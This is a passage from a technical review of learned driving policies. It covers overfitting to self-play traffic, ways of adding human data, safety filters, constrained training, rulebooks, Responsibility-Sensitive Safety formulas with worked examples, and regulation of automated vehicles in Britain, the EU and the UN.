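The scores alone are weak evidence that the self-play policy overfitted to its training traffic. The IDM planner and PDM-Closed did not train among any traffic, so they can't have overfitted to it, yet their scores also fell when IDM cars replaced self-play cars. The IDM planner's score fell by 27% and PDM-Closed's by 17%, compared with 22% for the self-play policy. Self-play traffic seems to be easier for all three. One likely reason is that the simulator removes each car when it reaches its goal, and self-play cars tend to hurry, so the road clears sooner.

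At-fault collisions make a better case:

| Surrounding traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Aggressive | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| IDM | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Cautious | 1.0% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Replayed recordings | 3.1% | 21.2% | 14.6% |

When IDM cars replaced the self-play cars, PDM-Closed's rate roughly doubled, while the self-play policy's rose eightfold. SMART provides further support, because it learned from human recordings and had its best score among replayed recordings, where the other planners had their worst or nearly their worst.

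More training did not close the gap. The designers tested the self-play policy at intervals over 100 billion training steps, equivalent to about 300 years of driving. Its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero among cars driven by the same policy but remained about ten times higher among IDM cars, with no steady improvement. A second policy, whose reward also had terms for comfort and lane keeping, had an even wider gap. In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, however, training on more varied maps greatly reduced collisions among IDM cars. More varied maps may therefore help even when longer training on the same maps does not, although the two sets of policies differed in other ways.

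The self-play policy drove almost as well among unfamiliar aggressive cars as among its own copies, scoring 58.4 and causing collisions in 0.9% of drives. It had trained with a collision weight of 0.5, which is closer to the aggressive style's 0.2 than to the 3 used for both the normal and cautious styles. The policy therefore had most difficulty with drivers unlike itself, which in this benchmark were the slower and more hesitant ones.

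### What the missing traffic lights do to the results

The 21.2% collision rate among replayed recordings probably overstates how often the policy would hit cars driven by real people, because replayed cars never brake for it. The simulator also has no traffic lights or stop signs, although many of the recorded drivers must have been responding to them. The policy might enter a junction when its light had been red in the recording and hit a car that had a green light, and the benchmark could count that collision against the policy.

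PDM-Closed caused far fewer collisions in the same recorded traffic, partly because it often made little progress. It reached its goal in only 21% of drives, compared with 64% for the self-play policy. Neither planner had the information a human driver would use to decide who goes first, so the benchmark is a poor test of driving at junctions with signals.

The designers expected removing cars at their goals to reduce the harm from the missing lights. Removal does stop finished cars from blocking the road, but it also benefits hurried traffic by making it disappear, which makes the styles harder to compare.

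### Why the cautious style collided more than the normal one

The designers also used each of the three styles to control the car under test among IDM cars. The aggressive style collided most, reached the most goals and gave the least comfortable ride. The cautious style reached the fewest goals and collided slightly more often than the normal one. The designers attribute the extra collisions to hesitation, which they say can provoke unsafe interactions.

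That explanation is possible, but IDM cars are a poor test of it because they brake for a car ahead in their lane however long it hesitates. Hesitation could still be dangerous when the car stops halfway across another lane, since IDM cars don't anticipate a vehicle cutting across their path.

The reward weights allow other explanations. The normal and cautious styles have the same penalty for a collision, so the cautious car has no stronger reason to avoid one. What differs is mostly speed, comfort and lane position:

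| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Maximum speed when reaching the goal | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Preferred offset from the lane centre | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The comfort term penalises braking harder than 3 m/s². At the cautious setting, the car loses 1 point for one second of such braking, twice as many as at the normal setting, and 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s. The cautious setting therefore slightly increases the incentive to brake too gently in an emergency. It also favours driving to one side of the lane, which may leave less room for passing traffic.

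Too little training on the cautious weights could also be a factor. Most of them lie at the very edge of the training range, so the network would seldom have encountered that combination. The designers also saw some drives that did not match their labels, such as an aggressive car in the wrong lane and a normal car that failed to complete a left turn.

When a single style controlled every car in a scene, the cautious style scored worst on a measure of collision realism, below even the aggressive one. This suggests that IDM cars reacting badly to hesitation are not the only cause of the problem. The normal and cautious styles differed in seven weights, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Training data, speed and comfort are all still possible explanations, and changing one weight at a time would take little work and help check them.

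The labels are also relative to the simulation, so "normal" does not necessarily mean closest to human driving. The aggressive style stayed closest to the recorded human trajectories, with an average error of 7.3 metres on the interactive scenes, compared with 9.5 for the normal style and 9.8 for the cautious one. The designers attribute this to its higher speed, which was nearer to the human average.

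### A planner that waits behind cautious drivers

PDM-Closed's lowest score on the interactive scenes was 16.5, when the surrounding cars were cautious. It reached its goal in only 17% of those drives, compared with 35% among aggressive cars, and it seldom caused a collision in either case. The designers say that cautious cars block the way and that a planner that cannot negotiate gets stuck behind them.

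The figures only partly support this. The self-play policy can change lanes and push in, yet its goal completion also fell, from 96% among aggressive cars to 76% among cautious ones. Cautious traffic slows everyone down, and the recordings allow only nine seconds to reach the goal. Still, PDM-Closed lost about half its score when traffic changed from aggressive to cautious, while the self-play policy lost a quarter. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed did slightly worse among replayed recordings than among cautious cars, so the weakness matters mainly where drivers have to work out who goes first.

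The hybrid planner is designed to combine the strengths of PDM-Closed and the self-play policy. It follows PDM-Closed as long as at least one of the 15 proposed paths is acceptable. If every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the planner simulates the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and chooses the best.

Combining the planners worked better than using either alone in 15 of the 16 combinations of traffic and scene set. Among IDM cars on the interactive scenes, it cut the self-play policy's at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%. It reached its goal in only 67% of drives, down from 80%, but compensated with smoother, better-aligned driving. Among replayed recordings, it still caused collisions in 14.6% of drives. The method therefore reduces the effects of overfitting but does not remove it.

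The hybrid planner scored lower in interactive scenes when it looked more than a second ahead. Its designers attribute this to the assumption that other cars keep moving as before whatever the planner does, which makes longer plans too conservative. Trautman had earlier found the same problem in robots that froze in crowds.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

A developer can also change what the policy learns from self-play in the first place. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the June 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, adds a small amount of recorded human driving. The researchers first train an imitation policy $\tau$ on the recordings and freeze it. They then train the driving policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitator:

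$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

Training minimises the total $\mathcal{L}$. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ for the same observation $o$. It is largest when the driving policy gives very low probability to an action that the imitator would often take. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

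The thirty minutes of data consist of 200 nine-second recordings, each of a Waymo car driven by an expert human. An imitator trained on so little data completes only 37% of replayed scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Self-play among copies of the imitator raises this to 97%.

On 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic, the human data cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. The worst at-fault impact was also milder, changing the car's speed by 7.4 m/s instead of 14.8 m/s. But the policy left the road in 1.4% of drives instead of 0.6%, and its overall success rate stayed at 97%. In this test, the data mainly replaced one kind of failure with another, although a collision is usually more serious than leaving the road.

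Cornelisse and colleagues also selected 200 scenes with many crossing paths. The table shows at-fault collision rates there for policies trained on 50,000 maps.

| Human driving used | Among replayed recordings | Among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The reported margins of error are about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Human data clearly helps in recorded traffic, but its benefit among IDM cars is smaller and less consistent, which would be expected if the policy is learning human habits specifically rather than how to cope with any driver. These rates cannot be compared with those from BehaviorBench because the two studies use different rules for assigning fault and different limits on how the car can move.

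The data also made the driving less hurried. The average drive took 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 for plain self-play, and the average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6. In videos, the new policy kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded more at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the hurried driving under plain self-play to discounting. With their discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal shrinks to 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. The penalty for straying from human driving was enough to slow the policy down despite this loss, with no change to the reward for arriving or the penalty for crashing.

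Policies trained only among replayed recordings caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of drives when tested among recordings, a lower rate than any self-play policy. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Training among recordings can therefore lead to overfitting, as self-play can, because a policy can come to depend on cars that never respond to it.

### A model of human driving as a reference

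*SPACeR* (2025) guides the self-play policy at every step with a much larger model trained to imitate the driving in Waymo recordings. This reference model receives information about the whole scene, whereas the policy controlling each car receives only information about that car's surroundings. The policy earns more reward for actions to which the reference model assigns higher probability, and a separate penalty keeps its action probabilities close to the reference model's.

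The method scored 0.741 for realism on a Waymo test that compares simulated traffic with recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, and the best imitation model scored 0.766. The best of 32 simulated runs strayed from the recorded path by 4.1 metres on average, instead of 12.7. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Adding only the reward for likely actions gave a realism score of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 for the task reward alone in the same set of trials.

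Even a weak reference, with a realism score of only 0.64, was enough to produce a policy that scored 0.73, so the policy must have learned much of its driving from something other than the reference. Removing the reward for reaching a destination did not make the traffic less realistic. The researchers had found that this reward encourages cars to accelerate unnaturally, and that removing cars when they reach their goals makes the remaining scene easier.

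A more realistic driving model is not necessarily safer among people. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused more collisions among recorded traffic than their own policy, which scored 0.725. The Waymo measure can also penalise legal driving. In one scene, the simulated car lost points for legally driving straight on because the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

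SPACeR also used its cars as traffic for testing 38 other planners. The planners' scores agreed less with their scores in replayed recordings than when an imitation model drove the traffic. SPACeR interprets this as a sign that its cars react more to the planner. That may be right, but erratic simulated traffic would also lower agreement, so the interpretation needs support from the videos or from tests with people.

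### Opponents trained to cause confusion

Developers can make the other cars search for the learner's weaknesses instead of making them drive more like humans. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the simulator gives half of the cars in each episode a probing role, while the other half drive normally. All the cars run the same network.

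The network estimates its own uncertainty by evaluating a situation five times with different parts of itself switched off at random. If the five answers disagree, it is unsure. A probing car earns extra reward for increasing this uncertainty $U$ in its three nearest neighbours:

$$R_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big(U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\big)$$

Rewarding the change stops a probing car from merely staying near a driver that is already confused. As the normal drivers get used to one trick, the reward for it shrinks and the probing cars have to find another. Probing starts only halfway through training, so that the policy can learn to drive first. In later tests, every car takes the normal role.

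The results are modest. On Waymo scenes, the method scored 99.4% and plain self-play scored 99.3%, but the method collided more often (2.25% against 1.92%) and also left the road more often. Marvi and colleagues then tested the policies on nuPlan scenes without retraining. There, the method scored 99.1% and self-play scored 98.0%, with nearly identical collision rates of 9.5% and 9.6%. On a third dataset, Argoverse 2, the method scored 82.4% and self-play scored 78.0%.

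The nuPlan scores are hard to interpret. Marvi and colleagues define the score as reaching the goal without a collision, so with a collision rate of 9.5% it should be at most 90.5%, but the reported score is higher. The two figures must measure different things. Until the discrepancy is explained, the safest reading is that probing opponents made little difference to collisions in unfamiliar scenes and may have helped the policy reach its goal.

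The uncertainty estimate looks more useful. Cars with the highest uncertainty estimates failed 14.8 times as often as those with the lowest. An engineer could use the estimate to find the situations where a policy most needs more training.

### Mixing several kinds of driver

Another remedy is to train among many different drivers. Gigaflow did this by giving every car its own reward weights, and BehaviorBench describes the approach as an effective but resource-intensive answer to overfitting. Marvi and colleagues trained a simplified, smaller-scale version that varied three reward weights. It scored 94.7% on the Waymo scenes, compared with 99.3% for plain self-play. They argue that the network drives worse because it has to represent conflicting goals. However, they trained for 1.5 billion steps, compared with about a trillion for Gigaflow, so the network may have needed more training.

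Reward conditioning doesn't guarantee good behaviour among strangers either, since the policy that Wei and colleagues tested on BehaviorBench still needed retraining.

DriveZero tested self-play by adding copies of the policy to its recorded and IDM traffic, and found no consistent advantage. Copies may add little once the traffic contains several kinds of driver. The evaluations may also have included few situations in which the extra practice would matter.

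Cornelisse and colleagues suggest some mixtures that would take fewer resources. The model that imitates human drivers could control some of the surrounding cars during self-play, some cars could be made blind to their neighbours, or training could finish among recordings of drivers who don't give way. They leave these ideas for later work, so there are no results to compare yet.

### From one traffic culture to another

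A car that has overfitted to other drivers has learned how likely drivers in one population are to brake, yield or keep going, and it relies on those odds everywhere. Where drivers give way less readily than in training, it will push in front of people who don't make room for it. If it trained among drivers who never give way, it may wait for a gap even when others would let it in.

A driving policy can become less safe when it moves to gentler traffic. The BehaviorBench self-play policy caused collisions in 0.5% of drives among hurried copies of itself and in 5.9% among cautious cars. Something similar could happen if a company trained a car in a city where drivers clear junctions quickly, then used it in one where they pause halfway. An assertive car might drive into a space that drivers in the first city would already have left.

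BehaviorBench tests this idea fairly directly, since it keeps the roads the same and changes only the drivers. But its driving styles come from a simulator, and its recordings all come from American cities. The nuPlan and Argoverse tests by Marvi and colleagues used other datasets, but the roads changed along with the drivers, and the surrounding cars replayed fixed paths. In such a test, a policy would crash if it wrongly predicted yielding or if it misinterpreted an unfamiliar road. Neither experiment trains a policy on one country's driving habits and tests it among drivers who react according to another's.

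Cornelisse and colleagues cite *Learning to drive in new cities without human demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that self-play can adapt a policy to a new city, given the local road maps and the starting positions and speeds of local traffic. This information doesn't directly show who gives way at a narrow junction or how long drivers tolerate someone who hesitates.

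Recordings of local drivers could show what those drivers usually do, and if 30 minutes is enough, they would be cheap to collect. But Cornelisse and colleagues tested their method only on more scenes from the same dataset, and they note that it contains fairly few interactions. Thirty minutes of recordings from a new city, or 200 nine-second clips, might include only a handful of disputed merges, too few to show how local drivers usually handle them.

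## Rules imposed on a learned driver

Changing the reward or the training traffic makes some kinds of driving more likely but does not rule any out. To rule one out, developers impose limits that apply whatever the policy has learned.

One reason for such limits is that a penalty large enough to prevent very rare accidents makes the learning signal too noisy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes another problem, with testing. To show by test driving alone that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, a developer would have to drive it about 30 billion miles. Shorter tests can easily mislead, because a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours still has a 37% chance of completing a million test hours without one. The developer would have to start again after any change to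 the planning software, including retraining a learned policy. Retraining doesn't change a rule outside the policy, so engineers don't have to verify the rule again.

The Mobileye paper also gives a reason to doubt that simulated miles can replace real ones. A simulator that accurately predicts one policy's accident rate may be wrong about the next policy's, because the new policy might occasionally do something that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones.

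### Filters, caps and ranked rules

A safety filter sits between the policy and the controls. At each step the policy proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the car could still avoid a collision after taking it. If not, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes the check, or brakes. The filter can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to prevent collisions, not drive the car to a destination. Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement called simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when necessary. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of Mobileye's model, cites this earlier work.

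Braking is a good fallback for a car following another, but a poor one for a car halfway across an oncoming lane. A filter for left turns must therefore check, before the car enters the junction, that the car can get all the way across.

The second method, constrained reinforcement learning, puts a cap on expected collisions during training. If $G$ is the return, $N$ the number of collisions in a drive and $d$ the cap, the program looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

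$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[N] \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, which acts as a price per collision. The program trains the policy for a while to maximise $\mathbb{E}[G] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[N]$, measures the average number of collisions per drive $\bar N$, and then adjusts the price:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta(\bar N - d)\big)$$

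Here $\eta$ scales each adjustment to the collision penalty. Suppose the cap is one collision in 1,000 drives and $\eta$ is 1,000. While the policy collides once in 100 drives, each adjustment raises the penalty by 9. If the rate falls to one in 2,000, each adjustment lowers it by 0.5. Under the gap rule, with a reward of 1 for crossing, a waiting penalty of 0.01 per second and a safe gap ten seconds away, a collision penalty of 99 makes the car refuse any gap with a risk above 0.1%. The engineer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and training sets the penalty needed to achieve it. The collision penalty also starts low and grows while the policy improves, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for a hand-written penalty.

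A cap on the average collision rate does little to limit the risk of any single turn. A car that took a 2% risk of collision on one drive in 20, and no risk on the others, would meet a cap of one collision in 1,000 drives. The cap also applies only to the training traffic, and nothing enforces it once the car is on the road. For a target of one accident in a billion drives, the program could not measure $\bar N$ well enough to set the penalty.

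The third method compares whole plans using a list of rules ranked by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it. Violations of a lower rule matter only when the higher rules don't settle the choice.

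Suppose a van has stopped in the lane, and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, respecting the line second and avoiding delay third, the car stays behind the van, even for an hour. If engineers add a rule against blocking traffic and rank it above the rule about the line, the car goes round as soon as the oncoming lane is clear. If the car instead minimised a weighted sum of penalties for breaking the rules, it would cross after a wait that depended on the weights and that nobody had deliberately chosen.

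The order can be partial, so some rules may have no priority over each other. Engineers then don't have to rank rules when they can't agree on the ranking, but the car needs another way to choose between plans the partial order does not rank. Censi and colleagues also derive which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. A company could use this to add the customs of a new city without weakening its rules on collisions.

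### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of imposed rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the 2017 Mobileye paper proposed. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls it widely adopted. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others, and RSS translates this duty of care into formulas that a program can check. It starts from five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

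RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a motorway with traffic on every side cannot stop the others from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by not driving at all.

The first rule gives the formula for following distance. In the worst case the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, might be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The safe distance is the shortest gap at which they still don't touch:

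$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

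Suppose one car follows another, both at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, while the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car could cover 7.25 metres and reach 15 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 28.1 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 12.25 metres, so the safe distance is 23.1 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it needs only 18.75 metres to stop after it starts braking, and the safe distance falls to 13.8 metres.

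RSS has another formula for cars that approach each other in the same lane, as when one pulls out to pass a parked vehicle. It assumes that both cars brake and that the one on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. With the same speeds, response time and acceleration, and braking of 4 m/s² by the car on the wrong side and 3 m/s² by the other, the safe distance is about 80 metres. Such a rule could have prevented some of the Tartu policies' head-on standoffs.

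When the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe, the rear car has until the end of its response time to react. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the distance is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not set off before then. Each nearby vehicle can limit the car's acceleration, and the strictest limit applies. The calculation stays fast in heavy traffic because it handles each vehicle separately rather than in combination with others.

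A filter could use the formula more strictly and block any action that would make the distance unsafe. Suppose the car in the example has a gap of 24 metres, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The gap would shrink to 23.99 metres and the safe distance would grow to 23.98, so the filter allows it. If the policy then proposes the same action again, the gap would shrink to 23.96 metres and the safe distance would grow to 24.8, so the filter blocks it.

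### How the assumptions set the style

The formula's assumptions affect how assertively the car drives, even though the formula has no setting for assertiveness. The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the example with rear braking of 4 m/s².

| Assumption | Safe distance at 14 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 23.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 34.8 m |
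| Front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 10.9 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 35.4 m |

The first of these distances is almost exactly the desired gap for an IDM car at this speed with common settings. The other is a headway of just under one second. At 28 m/s, a motorway speed, the formula gives 70 metres if the rear car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s² and 35 metres if it is assumed to brake at 6 m/s². Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on faster roads to leave at least two seconds, which is 56 metres at 28 m/s, so a car could satisfy RSS with the 6 m/s² setting while following more closely than the Code recommends.

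The Mobileye paper acknowledges that its safety guarantee depends on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. Assuming harder braking makes the guarantee hold in more cases but leads to extremely defensive driving. Assuming gentler braking improves traffic flow, but the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. Because the rear car cannot measure the brakes of the car ahead, the paper argues that regulators should decide which assumptions a driver may make. It would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for computers, which usually respond faster than people.

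A developer can shorten the gap in front of the rear car by assuming that it will brake harder, but this assumption also carries risk, some of it for whoever is behind. In an emergency the car must actually brake that hard, and a driver following too closely may then run into it.

### What the proof covers

The main advantage claimed for RSS is that engineers can prove what it guarantees. If every driver kept to its assumptions and responded properly to every dangerous situation, there would be no collisions. The Mobileye paper proves this for a single lane by showing that the car moves from one safe situation to the next without hitting anything in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the same part of the model, movement along a lane. Its method then produces Python code to which the proofs also apply, so a programming error is less likely to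 break the guarantee.

The proof holds only if the rule receives accurate measurements. If the car ahead is travelling at 13 m/s but the sensors report 14, the formula gives 23.1 metres when the true safe distance is 24.8. A margin can cover an error this small, but if the sensors miss the car ahead entirely, the rule does nothing. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites a version of RSS that allows for uncertain perception.

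RSS is also meant to permit some assertive driving. The Mobileye paper rejects one reading of the duty of care, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust, because in most societies that rule would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. It treats the line between the two as dependent on what a particular society accepts. This description is fair, though in practice whoever chooses the braking values decides where the line falls.

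### Caution, parameters and courtesy

A common objection is that RSS is too cautious for dense traffic. A lane of 5-metre cars keeping exactly the safe distance at 14 m/s could carry about 1,800 cars an hour with rear braking of 4 m/s², and about 2,700 with 6 m/s². Human drivers also tend to fill large gaps. If another car moves into the middle of a 23.1-metre gap at the same speed, it leaves 9 metres to the car behind. Applied literally, the single-lane rule would then make that car brake at 4 m/s² to about 10.7 m/s, a loss of nearly a quarter of its speed. If this happens often, the car keeps falling back, and the driver behind it has to brake each time.

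*ScenePilot* also describes the formulas as intentionally conservative, and presents this as desirable in a guarantee for cars on the road. However, it needs a looser version to generate difficult test scenes for automated cars, because a strict formula would exclude many scenes in which a collision is still physically avoidable.

Another reply is to estimate the parameters from local traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other road users, estimates the acceleration and braking limits in RSS from vehicles' recorded movements, partly to reduce RSS's excessive caution. For motorways it uses a response time of 0.8 seconds. Estimating the limits from recordings makes sense for prediction, but it would be risky for setting a car's following distance. Drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so the recordings will usually understate how hard they could brake. If a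 program estimated from gentle driving that the car ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it would accept the 10.9 metres in the table, less than half the distance it needs if that car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

RSS does not cover courtesy either. A car that cuts into every gap just large enough to be safe breaks none of its rules, even if it makes a long line of drivers slow down. One answer is to put courtesy in the reward, for instance through the term that Sun and colleagues proposed, and keep RSS as a minimum that no reward can override. That division seems sensible, but it means a car can satisfy RSS and still drive in a way that people dislike.

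*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS would hold a vehicle responsible for departing from the prescribed response even when the departure helped other road users. For example, if a car has come slightly too close to the one ahead while a lorry behind it is struggling to stop, braking less hard might prevent a serious collision. RSS deliberately leaves such judgements out of its basic response. The Mobileye paper considers requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but rejects the idea because the car might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The paper's fifth rule does leave some room for judgement, since it requires a car to avoid an accident when it can do so without causing another.

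It is unclear how much these rules slow real traffic. It is hard to find an experiment, even among the simulation studies of 2025 and 2026, that runs the same learned driver with and without RSS and measures both collisions and traffic flow. The lane figures above are calculations that assume every driver keeps exactly the minimum distance. The nearest comparison is the hybrid planner on BehaviorBench, which caused fewer collisions among IDM cars than the self-play policy alone but reached its goal less often. That planner used different rules, and the benchmark did not measure delay to other drivers. A useful experiment would test several braking values in light and heavy traffic and measure both collisions and the time surrounding cars lose.

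### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter also affects training. Under the gap rule, the collision penalty makes a car reject a tight gap. If a filter is active during training and blocks every dangerous turn, the policy never receives that penalty, however large it is, so the penalty cannot teach it which gaps are dangerous.

Suppose the filter blocks an attempt with probability $q$. A blocked car pays a charge $u$ and then waits $T$ seconds for a safe gap, at a cost of $c$ per second. If it gets across in either case, trying is better than waiting whenever

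$$q < \frac{cT}{cT+u}$$

If there is no penalty for being blocked, the right-hand side is 1, so the policy should attempt every gap that the filter has any chance of allowing. The filter then determines which gaps the car takes, and therefore its driving style. With $c$ = 0.01, $T$ = 10 and a penalty of 0.1, the policy should attempt a gap only if the chance of being blocked is below 50%. A penalty of 0.9 lowers that threshold to 10%.

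What the policy learns also depends on which action the training program records. If the policy chooses "go", the filter brakes instead, and the program records "go" with no bad outcome, the policy learns that going was safe. Recording the braking is more accurate, but the policy still learns nothing about the collision the filter prevented.

The car therefore depends on the filter more than its designers may realise. Suppose a policy proposes one dangerous turn in every 100 drives, and the filter misses one dangerous turn in 1,000 because the sensors fail to detect an oncoming car. The car then crashes once in 100,000 drives. If training with the filter leads the policy to propose a dangerous turn on every drive, the car crashes once in 1,000 drives, even though the filter is no worse.

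The BehaviorBench self-play policy may have come to rely on its training traffic in a similar way. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because other drivers and filters fail for different reasons.

Adding the filter only after training avoids this reliance, but the policy was never overridden during training, so an override may leave it in situations it did not learn to handle, such as being stopped with the front of the car in another lane. A reasonable compromise is to train first without the filter, then continue with it switched on and penalise the policy for each intervention. During this second stage, engineers can periodically switch the filter off in simulation and count the collisions. If the number rises sharply as training continues, the policy is relying on the filter.

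### What standards and law ask for

The standard closest to RSS is IEEE 2846, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022. It lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake and how long a driver takes to respond, but it doesn't set their values. So two companies could both follow the standard in the same traffic while one keeps 23.1 metres from the car ahead and the other keeps 13.8.

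British law compares automated vehicles with human drivers instead of specifying a distance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles must be able to travel safely and legally, and the government must publish a Statement of Safety Principles to help judge whether they can. The draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published on 17 June, sets the minimum standard as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

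The government considers this standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It decided against a numerical target, partly because British fleets will for some time be too small to show statistically whether they meet one. It also decided against a stricter standard, which nobody had defined and which might delay the cars' introduction. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence had warned that a stricter standard might lead people who found the cars too cautious to drive more aggressively.

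The ten draft principles describe how a vehicle should behave, such as by anticipating hazards, being predictable and showing consideration around the people most at risk. None specifies how large a gap the vehicle should accept. In practice, driving examiners may have more influence on this, since the agency that runs British driving tests has adapted its assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

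The tenth principle is directly relevant to training. If a developer uses data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Recordings from six American cities would therefore be weak evidence, as would British recordings that included many drivers who tailgate.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, or that park themselves. It was in force in 2026, with its latest amendments consolidated in March. The regulation lists gap acceptance among the tactical functions of driving. It defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition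 does not specify a careful driver, so it may require less of automated vehicles in places where people drive badly.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted at the United Nations on 24 June 2026 for identical sets of rules under two international agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force, although news reports called the rules adopted. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft regulation in a notice dated 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, leaves each country to decide how to use the rules. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States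 will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They will do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the authorities review. Sidley notes that the global version sets no numerical performance requirements. One of its general requirements is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". RSS could help support a safety case because it defines what causing a collision means, but the manufacturer would still have to defend the braking values it uses.

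The UN rules also address excessive caution through a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal from April to clarify this requirement. It would let a car join a motorway from a slip road or wait at an unprotected turn even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. The proposal would therefore allow both the driver who waits for the 9-second gap in the opening example and the one who makes others slow down a little. It does not specify how long a car can wait before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

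### When a car may break a traffic rule

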